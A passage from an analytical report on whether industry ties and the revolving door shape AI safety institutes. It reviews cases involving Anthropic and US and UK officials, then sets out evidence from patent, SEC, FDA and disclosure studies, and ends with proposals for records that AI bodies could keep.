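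Former officials also advise AI companies. In August 2025, Anthropic announced a National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council, whose members included the former senators Roy Blunt and Jon Tester and a former acting defence secretary, Patrick Shanahan. The council is supposed to help the company find uses for AI in government and work with public agencies. It advises in private, so outsiders can't easily see what it has produced.

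The connections of Anthropic's advisers did not protect the company from the Pentagon. Mitchell reported that by April 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to give the military unrestricted use of its technology. The National Security Agency was still reportedly using Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. The model's usefulness to a spy agency explains this at least as well as any adviser's contacts do.

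### Why both institutes dropped "safety"

Britain's government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. On 3 June the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced a new name for the American institute. The Verge described the American change as a shift in focus from overall safety to national security risks and to opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad.

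In Britain, the best-known people with industry ties were not in a position to cause these changes. Sunak had been out of office for seven months when the new government renamed the institute, and he joined Anthropic eight months after that. In his application to ACOBA, he cited the renaming as an example of how much policy had changed since he left. Booth-Smith joined Anthropic three months after the renaming.

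In the United States, Kelly left four months before the renaming. Lutnick had firm views, saying that "censorship and regulations" had been used under the guise of national security for far too long, and a director probably could not have talked him out of the change. Kelly's departure may still have made the institute easier to redirect, because it had no permanent head to object.

The changes of government better explain the timing. Britain renamed its AI institute seven months after an election brought Labour to power, and the United States renamed its own less than five months after Trump took office. But the two governments came from opposite sides of politics and still moved in a similar direction, so something else probably influenced both, such as competition with China or lobbying by the same companies.

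Some evidence is consistent with lobbying. In the month Britain renamed its institute, the government signed an agreement with Anthropic to explore using AI in public services and to work with the institute on security research. A company can gain influence through such a partnership without hiring anyone. But a government that badly wanted economic growth might have sought the partnership itself.

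Sacks is the hardest to fit into either explanation. He was the White House's AI adviser when Lutnick announced the American institute's new name, so he may well have had a say in it. But Trump had picked him as part of the change of government. Separating his influence from the president's would require evidence such as a memo in which Sacks proposed a change that nobody else in the administration had wanted.

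The change of agenda in 2025 was also smaller than the new names suggest. In 2024 the institutes' tests already concentrated on security problems such as cyberattacks, and Araujo and colleagues listed standards among the institutes' three core functions. Some critics were complaining that the institutes neglected innovation and national competitiveness, and others that they neglected bias and fairness. The new American name addressed only the first complaint.

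By August 2026, members of Congress were asking why the American centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. The centre has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story ABC News carried in November, that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office.

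The president was the same as in 2025, so a change of government cannot explain why the centre stopped publishing. The centre's leadership had changed repeatedly, but no public evidence connects the end of publication to Fall or Raman, and the White House itself had removed Burns. These changes look more like a way for the White House to control the centre than an independent cause.

### The charge that AI companies have captured the institutes

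The Revolving Door Project, an American group that campaigns against corporate influence in government, accuses Sacks of orchestrating giveaways to the AI and cryptocurrency industries. It expects him to keep doing so through the president's science council, which it calls a "who's who" of his venture capitalist peers and Silicon Valley executives. Some critics of the American centre also fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry.

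The centre is in a weak position. It gained early access to companies' models through voluntary agreements, including with OpenAI and Anthropic. Its budget is still $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. A company that disliked the centre's reports would have had reason to welcome the end of their publication.

But the industry does not seem to have wanted a weak centre. OpenAI asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The request could be self-interested, because a respected federal tester would strengthen the case against separate state laws, but a company hoping to avoid testing would be unlikely to make it. Some argue that closer ties to the White House could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding.

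The administration has also acted harshly against a leading AI company, which suggests that it does not simply serve the industry. In June 2026 Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic that led to its Fable and Mythos models being taken down, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Axios said the controls effectively created a licensing regime that could eventually affect other AI companies.

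Political control by the White House is a simpler explanation for the controls than capture of the government by Anthropic's rivals, and it would threaten the centre's independence just as much. Stigler's theory allows for such capture, since it describes industries that wanted rules to hurt their competitors. Showing it here would take evidence that Anthropic's rivals had asked for the controls, or had at least known about them in advance.

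### The charge that Anthropic and safety donors have captured government

Sacks made nearly the opposite accusation in October 2025, when he said that Anthropic was spreading fear about AI in order to capture its regulators. On this view, strict safety rules would burden smaller competitors, and the company was gaining influence by hiring former officials such as Kelly.

The criticism also concerns charitable money. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, has long funded work on catastrophic risks from AI. Its grants helped support the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays for technology specialists to work in Congress and federal agencies. Dustin Moskovitz, the grant-maker's main funder, was also an early investor in Anthropic. Critics think these ties could let one group of donors put its concerns about distant catastrophes ahead of problems such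 as bias or surveillance.

A donor, like a company that provides funding, can have influence without giving orders by choosing people who already share its concerns. Congressional offices are short of technical staff, so a specialist provided at no cost may shape which risks an office studies.

Defenders of these fellowships reply that fellows answer to the offices that host them, and that those offices would otherwise rely more on company lobbyists for technical advice. Both points have some force, but fellows who follow every instruction can still influence which questions their bosses think to ask.

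Whether the accusation against Anthropic holds depends on the details of each proposal, because a rule can hurt small competitors only if it applies to them. A rule that covered only the largest developers would burden Anthropic and spare start-ups.

If Anthropic set out to capture the Trump administration, it has had very little success. Fortune (2026) reported in June that no other technology company had faced such attacks from administration officials, and that Anthropic had refused to flatter or appease the White House. Burns lost his job after four days because of his background at Anthropic, which should have been an advantage if the company had captured the government.

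These setbacks are weak evidence about the years before 2025, when the Biden administration was more receptive to safety concerns, or about Britain, where Anthropic has a partnership with the government and hired a former prime minister and a former Downing Street chief of staff. They also don't show whether donor-funded fellows changed anything in Congress. To test this, a researcher could compare the bills and hearings of offices that hosted a fellow with those of offices that applied for one but did not get one. Both groups would already have been interested in AI, so it would be harder to attribute a difference between them to selection.

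## Statistical studies of regulators and advisory committees

Nobody can observe what the person in a single case, such as Sunak's or Snabe's, would have done without the tie. Studies of older regulated fields come closer to showing a tie's effect because they cover hundreds or thousands of decisions by people with and without ties. Their results conflict, partly because the researchers measured different things: how officials treat a future employer, how tough officials are in general, or what a former official's contacts are worth.

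### Patent examiners and the firms that hire them

The clearest evidence of favours comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. Its examiners decide whether to grant patents, and many leave to join law firms that file applications for inventors. An examiner with two years' experience earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000 a year, while a new patent attorney can earn up to $160,000.

*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked just over a million patent applications to the examiner who handled each one and to any law firm that later hired that examiner. Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them. The strictest comparison looked at how the same examiner treated different firms and adjusted for some firms doing better with every examiner. It found a gap of about 8.5 percentage points, against an overall grant rate of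 63%.

The patent office allocates applications more or less at random within each specialist unit, so examiners could not have produced this gap by choosing easy applications from firms they liked. It is also unlikely that they simply came to admire firms that sent them strong applications, because later patents cited the resulting patents 21% to 27% less often than others, which suggests they were of lower quality.

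Examiners were also more lenient toward some firms that did not hire them. Grant rates were about 5 percentage points higher for other firms in the same ZIP code as the examiner's eventual employer. This makes sense if examiners know where they want to live but not which firm will have a vacancy. The effect was also larger in years when firms were hiring many examiners.

The main weakness is that examiners didn't get their later jobs at random, so something particular to an examiner and a firm could still explain both the patents and the job. Tabakovic and Wollmann also stress that their results don't imply explicit deals and don't by themselves justify cooling-off periods, which could discourage talented people from becoming examiners.

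Patent examiners also have unusual freedom. A supervisor has to review each junior examiner's decision, but Tabakovic and Wollmann describe this review as mostly a formality. At an AI institute where several people check each evaluation, one person would have less opportunity to do favours.

### Securities lawyers who were tougher before they left

In *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes*, deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) followed 336 trial lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. The lawyers worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of them left for private law firms, some of which defend companies against the SEC.

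The researchers judged how tough each lawyer was by the damages the SEC collected, whether the case also led to criminal proceedings, and whether the lawyer charged the company's chief executive. They could not judge by who won, because 93% of the cases ended in a settlement.

According to deHaan and colleagues, SEC lawyers who later joined firms specialising in SEC cases had been tougher than their colleagues. Those hired by a firm at the 75th percentile of specialisation had collected 28% more in damages than those hired by a firm with a typical degree of specialisation. They were also 6.8% more likely to have had a case lead to criminal proceedings and 7.4% more likely to have charged the chief executive. This fits Che's theory that officials who expect employers to pay for expertise will build it up in office and enforce the rules more aggressively as a result.

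On some measures, however, enforcement was weaker by lawyers based in Washington, who had more access to the SEC's leaders, and by those who joined firms with many former SEC staff. Most of the other checks for leniency, which covered situations such as a lawyer's last year at the SEC, still pointed towards tougher enforcement.

These findings do not necessarily contradict those about patent examiners. Suppose a lawyer usually wins $13 million in cases where colleagues would win $10 million, but only $9 million against a law firm the lawyer hopes to join. This lawyer would look tough compared with colleagues, but lenient towards that firm compared with the lawyer's usual results. DeHaan and colleagues mainly compared lawyers with other lawyers, whereas Tabakovic and Wollmann compared how each examiner treated different firms.

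The SEC does not release data on people it investigated but did not charge, which is a more serious problem for anyone interested in agendas. A lawyer who wanted to do a favour could recommend dropping the case, which would be more discreet than asking for low damages. DeHaan and colleagues tried to address this by examining cases with heavy media coverage, where lawyers probably had little choice about bringing charges and could show leniency only later. They found no sign of leniency in these cases, but the test is indirect.

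They also looked at a smaller set of lawyers who had come to the SEC from private firms, and found no systematic difference in their results. Siegel and Burns moved in the same direction, from technology companies to AI safety bodies. The finding is mildly reassuring, but the comparison covered only 195 pairings of a lawyer with a case, and a tie to a law firm that defends many clients is weaker than a tie to a former employer whose own product is being tested.

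### Bank regulators and other federal staff

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected the online CVs of 34,064 people who had worked for American bank regulators. More regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was heavy, and more people also joined the regulators at those times. If banks hired regulators as a reward for leniency, one would expect fewer to leave when enforcement was heavy.

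Lucca and colleagues think a "regulatory schooling" explanation fits better. On this view, people join a regulator to learn complicated rules and then sell that knowledge to companies. Regulators might then favour needlessly complicated rules, because complexity makes their knowledge more valuable. Similarly, the staff of an AI institute could benefit from safety standards so intricate that companies had to hire the people who wrote them.

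The paper acknowledges that its test is naive to some extent. It compares the number of regulators leaving with the amount of enforcement in each state, but does not examine how individual regulators treated the banks that later hired them. A state's regulators could be strict on the whole while a few lenient ones got the best jobs.

Another possibility is that banks in trouble need people who can fix their problems. *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* gives some support to this. Financial firms that employed former regulators were more likely to have a chief risk officer and a board committee for overseeing risk. The paper found little evidence of lower fines in the two years before or after the hire. Because its data covered only enforcement that regulators had made public, it concluded that if firms and regulators are trading favours, it is "not flagrant".

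A much larger study by Kalmenovitz and colleagues (2025), summarised by Charles-Cadogan, points the other way. It used payroll records on 22 million American federal employees. Officials whose salary passes a certain threshold face restrictions on what they can do after leaving, and a suspicious number earned just under it. In agencies with broad powers and frequent contact with high-paying industries, the researchers estimated that 49% of regulators responded to the prospect of outside jobs, and gave up 7.4% of their potential pay to keep those jobs open to them.

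Regulators who went through the revolving door also started fewer enforcement actions and wrote rules that cost companies less to follow. This is the opposite of the stricter enforcement that Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang found. It is also the closest any of these studies comes to measuring an agenda, because starting a case and writing a rule are both choices about what to pursue. But people who plan to leave may differ from their colleagues in other ways, and rules that cost companies less are not necessarily worse.

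### What a former official's contacts are worth

Companies may hire former officials for who they know, even if those officials did nothing wrong in office. The best measurement of this comes from data on Washington lobbyists who once worked for a member of Congress. Nancy Taylor, for example, had been a health-policy director on a Senate committee under Orrin Hatch, and colleagues said she would keep bringing in business as long as Hatch stayed in the Senate.

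Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving door lobbyists*, found that lobbyists' revenue fell by 24% when the senator they had worked for left office. Lobbyists keep their expertise when a senator leaves, so the drop is a reasonable estimate of what the contact was worth. For the median lobbyist, the drop was about $182,000 a year in client fees.

Lobbyists' revenue fell within six months of the departure of the senator they had worked for, and it stayed lower for years. The fall was 36% for lobbyists whose senator had sat on the powerful Finance Committee, while those whose senator had sat on neither of the two main budget committees had no clear loss. The main estimate depends on only 88 lobbyists whose senator left office. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues also have no direct evidence that clients got anything for their money, although clients presumably expected to.

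Sunak and Booth-Smith both joined Anthropic after their party lost power, so by this reasoning their contacts among ministers had become less valuable. Their contacts in the civil service may have kept more of their value, because civil servants stay on after an election.

*The European Commission and the revolving door* (Luechinger and Moser, 2020) examined how share prices responded to 51 announcements that a listed company had recruited a former European commissioner, such as Martin Bangemann's move to Telefónica. According to FAU's *Do companies benefit from recruiting former EU Commissioners?* (2020), an article from Moser's university, the recruiting companies' shares rose by 0.57% on the day, after allowing for movements in the market or sector. For a company worth €20 billion, that would be €114 million.

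The gain was larger for people who had left office within the previous two years and for those who had been president or held an important portfolio. Share prices did not react when the same companies appointed supervisory board members who had not held top public office, so investors seem to value something particular to former commissioners. But the study measures what investors expect, and they might expect useful advice on EU law as well as favours. It also covers only listed companies, which excludes Vestager's post at a university.

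Investors also seem to like moves in the other direction. *The Value of the Revolving Door* (Lüchinger and Moser, 2014) found that a company's shares rose when one of its people received a senior appointment at the US Defense Department. This is closer to Snabe's case, although he kept his post at Siemens. Siemens's share price on the day of his appointment would be weak evidence either way, because a single day's movement could have many causes.

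Japanese government records offer some evidence on whether companies receive the benefits that investors expect from hiring former officials. *How firms, bureaucrats, and ministries benefit from the revolving door* (Incerti, 2025) uses data on the first jobs that Japanese civil servants took after leaving government between 2009 and 2019. Companies that hired a former official then received more in government loans than similar companies that did not. The difference was about 3 billion yen two to three years after the hire and had disappeared by the fifth year. The benefit came from hiring former officials of the finance ministry or the economy and trade ministry, while hires from other ministries made no clear difference.

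This could partly be because some companies already planned to borrow from the government and hired someone who could help. The result for all ministries combined is also no longer statistically significant when Incerti matches companies on two years of earlier data instead of one.

About half of the officials went to nonprofits or public corporations. Nonprofits with former officials as directors received government contracts about 50 million yen larger when the ministry negotiated them without competitive bidding. Incerti found no such effect from officials' first jobs alone, and suggests that some may wait out a two-year cooling-off period before joining a nonprofit they used to deal with. A register that records only the first job after government would not show these later moves.

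Incerti's interviewees often thought that former officials brought contacts but little technical skill. That is probably less true of former staff of AI institutes, who may know more about testing models than almost anyone else a company could hire.

### How drug advisers with company ties vote

Most members of AI advisory boards are outside experts rather than officials hoping for a new job. The committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on drugs are the closest parallel. Their members are mostly scientists, many of whom have worked for drug companies. They vote on particular questions, such as whether the FDA should approve a drug, but the FDA can ignore the result.

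Lurie, Almeida and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, studied 221 committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. At least one committee member or voting consultant declared a conflict of interest at 73% of them, but members rarely had to recuse themselves. The researchers also compared the votes of people with and without conflicts at 76 meetings that held a yes-or-no vote on a specific drug.

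People with a tie to the drug's maker or a competitor were 10% more likely to vote for the drug. Surprisingly, the effect was clearest for people with ties to competitors, who were 20% more likely to vote for it. Experts who work with any drug company may tend to think well of new drugs, or the competitors may have had similar drugs that would benefit from a favourable decision. Ties to the maker itself had no clear effect, but only 11 meetings were suitable for that comparison.

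Even the 10% figure is uncertain. When the researchers simulated how people with conflicts would have voted if they were just like their colleagues, the only significant difference was for ties to competitors. Managed Healthcare Executive (2006) noted that the published records may also be incomplete because people may not disclose all their conflicts.

*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) used far more data, covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 members from 1997 to 2011. It also separated members with ties only to the drug's sponsor, the company asking for approval, from members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors. The results are given as odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means that a member had the same odds of voting for the sponsor as a member with no ties. The table shows what the results would mean if members with no ties voted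 for the sponsor 60% of the time, a number chosen for illustration.

| Member's ties | Odds ratio | Chance of voting for the sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 60% |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 | 64% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 69% |
| Sits on advisory boards for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 88% |

The effect for members tied to both the sponsor and its competitors was not statistically significant. Their interests may roughly cancel out, because a vote that pleases one client may annoy another. They may also depend less on any single company. A third possibility is that companies seek them out for their expertise, while an expert who works with only one company is more likely to believe in its products.

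However, the difference between the two groups is less certain than it looks. The p-value for members with ties to both implies that their true odds ratio could plausibly be from about 0.8 to 1.8, a range that includes the 1.49 for members tied only to the sponsor. The study is therefore good evidence that exclusive ties are associated with favourable votes, but only weakly supports the idea that having several ties is harmless.

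Sitting on the sponsor's own advisory board had by far the largest effect on votes. According to Milbank (2016), owning a stake in the sponsor or giving paid talks for it was also associated with more favourable votes among members with no such tie to a competitor. Serving on an advisory board might have more influence than a one-off payment because board members spend time with the company's staff, hear the company's view of the evidence and may help to plan its research. They might feel the drug is partly their own project.

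But companies choose their advisers, and would naturally choose doctors who already like their drugs. The estimate is also imprecise. Its p-value implies an odds ratio from about 1.6 to 15, which would raise a member's chance from 60% to anywhere between 71% and 96%. Members' votes from before they joined the company's board would help separate the effect of joining from the company's choice of whom to invite.

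For AI safety bodies, these results suggest looking more closely at people who currently advise a single AI company than at people who have worked with several. That would make sense when a body rates one company's chatbot. It would make less sense when a body decides whether to recommend compulsory testing for every AI company, because an adviser's ties to three companies would not offset each other if all three preferred a weaker rule.

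### Whether excluding members would change the outcome

Lurie and colleagues recalculated each vote without the people who had conflicts of interest. At 31 meetings the result would have been less favourable to the drug, typically by three votes. At eight it would have been more favourable, and at four it would have stayed the same. The committee's majority would not have switched sides at any of the meetings.

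Excluding members with conflicts of interest makes no difference when nearly everyone agrees, but it can decide a close vote, which is probably when advice matters most. In 2005, an FDA committee considered the risks of three painkillers known as COX-2 inhibitors. Members who had received consulting fees from the drugs' makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. Without the conflicted members, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

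Recounting votes also leaves out the effect of what people said before the vote. A respected member with a conflict could persuade several colleagues who had none, and their votes would stay in the recount. To look for this, Lurie and colleagues checked whether committees with a larger share of conflicted members were more favourable to drugs. They found no relationship, but with so few meetings they could have missed a moderate effect.

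Excluding members with conflicts of interest can also deprive a committee of relevant expertise. A committee discussing whether the diabetes drug muraglitazar could damage the heart had no cardiologist present, partly because its only cardiologist had a conflict of interest.

Some advisers are tied to companies through organisations that the companies fund. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, point out that the FDA has given less attention to patient and consumer representatives on its committees who are active in groups funded by drug companies. Lurie and colleagues had found similar ties among members of the public who spoke at meetings. Of 44 statements from patient groups that mentioned a conflict of interest involving the organisation itself, 32 acknowledged money from a company that the meeting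 could affect. An adviser from a charity funded by an AI company would present the same problem, since they might truthfully declare that the company had never paid them.

### Payments that come after the vote

A company could also reward an adviser after a vote. Members use the FDA's disclosure form to report current and past interests, interests under negotiation, and consulting or speaking work from the previous 12 months. If a company first approached a member a year after a favourable vote, the form would not show it.

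Lurie and colleagues used the conflicts that people declared at each meeting, and Pham-Kanter used members' reported interests. Neither study counted payments that began later. A member who voted for a drug and then became a consultant to its maker could therefore be counted as having no ties. If many members did this, the studies would underestimate how closely votes are linked to company money.

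The better evidence about later rewards comes from studies of officials. The patent study worked because Tabakovic and Wollmann followed examiners from each decision to their next job. Charles-Cadogan also cites Katic and Kim (2024), who found that companies that hire regulators get better regulatory outcomes mainly just before the move. This timing would fit a reward for recent favours better than a benefit from the official's knowledge, which the company would gain only after the move.

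A researcher could apply this method to advisory committees by comparing what members received from a company in the five years after a vote. If members who voted for a drug received more from its maker than those who voted against it at the same meeting, that would be some evidence of a reward. But the company might prefer to work with people who like its drug, and members might not have expected any money when they voted. The evidence would be stronger if members voted more favourably towards companies known for hiring former committee members.

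### How far the results carry over to AI

The findings about contacts probably apply best to AI. A former minister who knows the right people should be about as useful to an AI company as to a bank or a telecoms company. Whether the findings about favours and toughness apply depends more on how an AI body works. Officials are more likely to do favours where one person has a lot of discretion and few people notice the result, as with patents. They are more likely to be tough where the work is public and future employers want people who are good at it, as with SEC cases.

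An AI institute's published report on a model publicly shows its testers' skill, and a tester who found a dangerous flaw would probably impress employers. But an official who was strict in the published tests could help a future employer by omitting an awkward question, and none of these studies would detect the omission.

The patent study's result about prospective employers is perhaps the most worrying for AI. Examiners were lenient towards many firms because they did not know which one would hire them. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, so an official who wants to work on them might see nearly every company the institute tests as a possible employer. A researcher looking for special treatment of one employer would then have few other companies to compare it with, and could find nothing even if the official were lenient towards all of them.

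Small sample sizes are another obstacle. To detect a gap of 8.5 percentage points reliably, a simple comparison would need about 500 decisions on future employers and another 500 on other companies. An institute that tested 30 models a year would need more than 30 years to reach that total, and by then the models, the tests and most of the staff would have changed.

### Data that would make such studies possible

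AI bodies could still collect the data researchers would need to use similar methods, particularly if several countries' institutes pooled their records. The table shows what each design would require.

| Existing study | What AI bodies would need to record | What researchers could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Patent examiners | Who worked on each evaluation, and each person's later jobs | Whether staff go easier on future employers |
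| SEC lawyers | Every serious problem that staff raised, including those left out of the report | Whether leniency happens before publication |
| Drug committees | Each adviser's vote or written advice, with their ties to every affected company | Whether advisers favour companies they work with |
| Lobbyists | Meetings between companies and officials, with the names of those present | Whether a company loses access when its contact leaves office |

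Lenient results would be much easier to interpret if an institute assigned qualified staff to models at random, roughly as the patent office does with applications, because officials could not have chosen to work on safer models. Small institutes with only one expert on biological weapons could not do this for every test, but they could do it for more routine work.

To help show whether ties to companies affect its agenda, a body could record, before each round of testing, every test that staff and advisers proposed, who proposed it, which tests it chose and why it rejected the others. It could then ask outside experts to rank the proposals by importance, without telling them which ones it had chosen. If the body kept rejecting tests that the experts ranked highly, and most of those tests would embarrass companies with ties to its staff or advisers, this would be fairly strong evidence that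 the ties had affected its agenda.

Even this would miss tests that nobody dared to propose. The outside experts could help by suggesting their own tests before they saw the list. They would also need to have no company ties, or at least ties to different companies, since experts who had all worked at the same AI companies might overlook the same problems.

Companies would object to publishing some of these records immediately, because a list of rejected tests could show attackers where a model had not been tested for weaknesses. A body could publish most of them after two or three years, when the models were out of date, or give researchers access under a confidentiality agreement. The Youth AI Safety Institute could start sooner than most, since it tests products on the market and already publishes many of its findings.

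## Experiments on whether disclosure works

Disclosure is the most common remedy for conflicts of interest. It costs little and lets advisers keep both their role and their outside income. In theory, people who know about a conflict will treat the advice with suitable caution. The studies of drug committees can't show whether this happens, because nobody held the same meetings with and without disclosure, but researchers can test it in experiments by choosing at random who learns about a conflict.

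### Guessing the value of a jar of coins

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, reported the classic experiment, which Cain's dissertation of the same name describes in detail. The participants were 147 students, some acting as advisers and the rest as estimators. Each of the six rounds had four steps:

1. Advisers examined a jar of coins closely. They knew that it held between $10 and $30.
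2. Each adviser wrote down a suggested value.
3. The experimenter shuffled the suggestions and gave one to each estimator.
4. Estimators saw the jar for about ten seconds, from about three feet away, and guessed its value.

Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. One group of advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, but the other two groups earned more when the guess was too high. Estimators advised by one of these two groups saw a note in large bold type under the adviser's suggestion explaining how the adviser was paid, while those advised by the other knew nothing about the conflict of interest.

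Advisers also gave a private best estimate and earned a bonus if it was accurate, so the researchers could see how much each adviser exaggerated. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| Average per round | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
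| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers with a hidden conflict suggested $3.32 more than they privately believed, and those with a disclosed conflict suggested $7.10 more. Estimators became more cautious, but offset only about two-thirds of the increase in suggestions. The average suggestion rose by $4.00 and the average guess by $1.33.

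The increases in exaggeration and in estimators' errors were statistically significant, while the changes in earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold. The average guess under disclosure was almost exactly right, but estimators still earned less because their individual guesses were further from the truth. Guesses of $10 and $26 for a jar worth $18 would average out exactly right, but neither would earn the estimator anything.

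Participants also tended to undervalue the coins, so an exaggerated suggestion sometimes pushed an estimator towards the right answer. Cain and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 261 people, using real Pittsburgh houses, whose value participants could judge better. Each adviser advised the same estimator for four rounds and had to write out the disclosure by hand.

The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Disclosing the conflict raised the average suggestion from about $236,000 to $255,000. Estimators' guesses rose from about $221,000 to $230,000, although that increase could be due to chance. Their earnings fell from $1.37 to $0.87 a round, a statistically significant drop. In later rounds the experimenters announced the previous house's real price, but this didn't clearly help.

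### Why the warning backfired

Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons why advisers exaggerated more. The first is strategic, since an adviser who expects the estimator to discount the suggestion can start from a higher number. The second is moral licensing, in which advisers feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned.

The evidence for moral licensing, in which people behave worse after behaving well, is less settled. *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (2025), a meta-analysis, concludes that the effect depends on whether others are watching. It also reports that many online studies failed to replicate the effect and that the evidence for purely private motives is inconclusive. But strategic exaggeration could explain the worse advice even if advisers felt no guilt.

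Estimators' mistakes are easier to explain, because people find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it, which psychologists call anchoring. In another experiment that Cain describes, 112 students answered questions such as how many people lived in the United States (281 million at the time). They first saw a suggested answer, which for that question was either 141 million or 422 million. Some also read a warning that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high or too low. Their answers still moved towards the suggestion, and the type of warning made no significant difference.

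Some advisers exaggerate a lot and others are honest, but a disclosure tells an estimator only how the adviser is paid. Even an estimator who could ignore the adviser's number would therefore not know how much to subtract from it.

### Following advice that people distrust

Disclosure can also pressure the person receiving the advice. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013), choosers picked one of two dice games with different prizes. Without an adviser, nearly everyone preferred game A. Advisers with a conflict of interest got their own chance at a prize only if the chooser picked game B, and most recommended game B.

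The choosers could see both lists of prizes. The share who picked the worse game was 42% when the adviser's interest was hidden and 76% when the adviser disclosed it. Yet among choosers whose adviser recommended the worse game, those who knew about the conflict trusted the advice less and were less pleased with their choice. They also felt more pressure to help the adviser and more uncomfortable about refusing. With larger prizes, including a $50 voucher, disclosure raised the share from 30% to 75%.

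When both people know that the adviser will gain, turning down the advice can feel like refusing the adviser a favour in person. *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2018), which mostly used medical scenarios, found that people also feel pressure because they worry that rejecting the advice will look like an accusation.

If this explanation is right, people should comply less when the adviser can't see that they are refusing a favour. Two further experiments in the 2013 paper support this:

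- When advisers disclosed the conflict themselves, 77% of choosers picked the worse game. This fell to 60% when the organisers disclosed it and the adviser knew, and to 43% when the adviser did not know.
- After a disclosure, 71% picked the worse game in front of the adviser. When the adviser left and they could change their minds, only 41% still wanted it.

Choosing in private only partly solved the problem. Among people who chose alone from the start, 42% picked the worse game after a disclosure, compared with 12% without one. Still, choosers gave up only small prizes to please a stranger. An official making a serious decision might find it easier to refuse.

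### When advisers can turn down the conflict

In all these experiments, the researchers assigned the conflict of interest and advisers could not avoid it. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) tested what happens when advisers can avoid the conflict.

The advisers knew how many dots in a large grid were filled, while the people they advised saw only a small corner of it. The first experiment, in which advisers could not avoid the conflict of interest, replicated the earlier result. The advisers' average suggestion was 29 dots too high when the conflict was hidden and 92 too high when they had to disclose it. The average guess by the people they advised rose from 14 dots too high to 100 too high.

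In the second experiment, advisers could choose between $5 for an accurate guess and $10 for a guess at least 100 dots too high. Without disclosure, 63% chose the payment that created a conflict. When they knew they would have to disclose it, 33% did. The average suggestion fell from 62 dots too high to 8, and the share of people who guessed within 10 dots of the correct number rose from 14% to 35%.

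In a third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, the share who accepted the conflict of interest fell by a similar amount, from 39% to 16%. When disclosure was voluntary, about 24% accepted it. Every adviser who refused the conflict chose to disclose their decision, as did 55% of those who accepted it.

This is the best experimental evidence in favour of disclosure. Disclosure works here because it changes what advisers do, so the people they advise don't have to work out how much to discount the advice. But advisers who avoided the conflict were still paid $5, whereas a professor who turns down a grant from an AI company may get nothing instead.

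The researchers also helped the voluntary version work by telling people whenever their adviser had chosen not to disclose. Outside the laboratory, people don't usually get this notice and can easily miss that an adviser has disclosed nothing. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) reports another experiment, in which people revealed favourable information and withheld less favourable information.

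American laws requiring disclosure of drug companies' payments to doctors have had mixed results. According to research reviewed in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, the federal law had little effect on average payments and led to higher payments to fewer doctors. Another study it cites found that in states that had to post such payments publicly, payments fell for doctors who accepted less than $100 and rose for those who accepted more. If AI advisers reacted similarly, disclosure would reduce small benefits such as free dinners but not large consulting contracts.

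### Doctors and journal reviewers

Professionals might be better than students at allowing for a conflict of interest. Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) asked 269 American doctors to judge summaries of invented drug trials, which varied in quality and in who had paid for them. According to NEJM Clinician, the doctors had less confidence in trials funded by drug companies and were less willing to prescribe the drugs tested in them.

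The doctors used the disclosure, but they may not have discounted industry-funded trials by the right amount. Kesselheim told Medical Xpress (2012) that they marked down good and bad ones by similar amounts. This worried the researchers, who thought a trial's credibility should depend mainly on its methods, according to the Petrie-Flom Center (2012). Some extra suspicion is reasonable, however, because companies can leave unfavourable results unpublished, and a summary of a well-run trial would not reveal that.

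A bigger problem is that the doctors knew the trials were invented and that the study was about funding disclosures, as NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) noted. They may have been more sceptical than they would be at work.

Two studies that hid their purpose did not find the same effect. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* (Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues, 2019), 395 Dutch psychiatrists rated an invented trial. They gave it 4.64 out of 10 for credibility when it disclosed industry funding and 4.76 when it did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet the same psychiatrists strongly agreed that drug companies can influence results.

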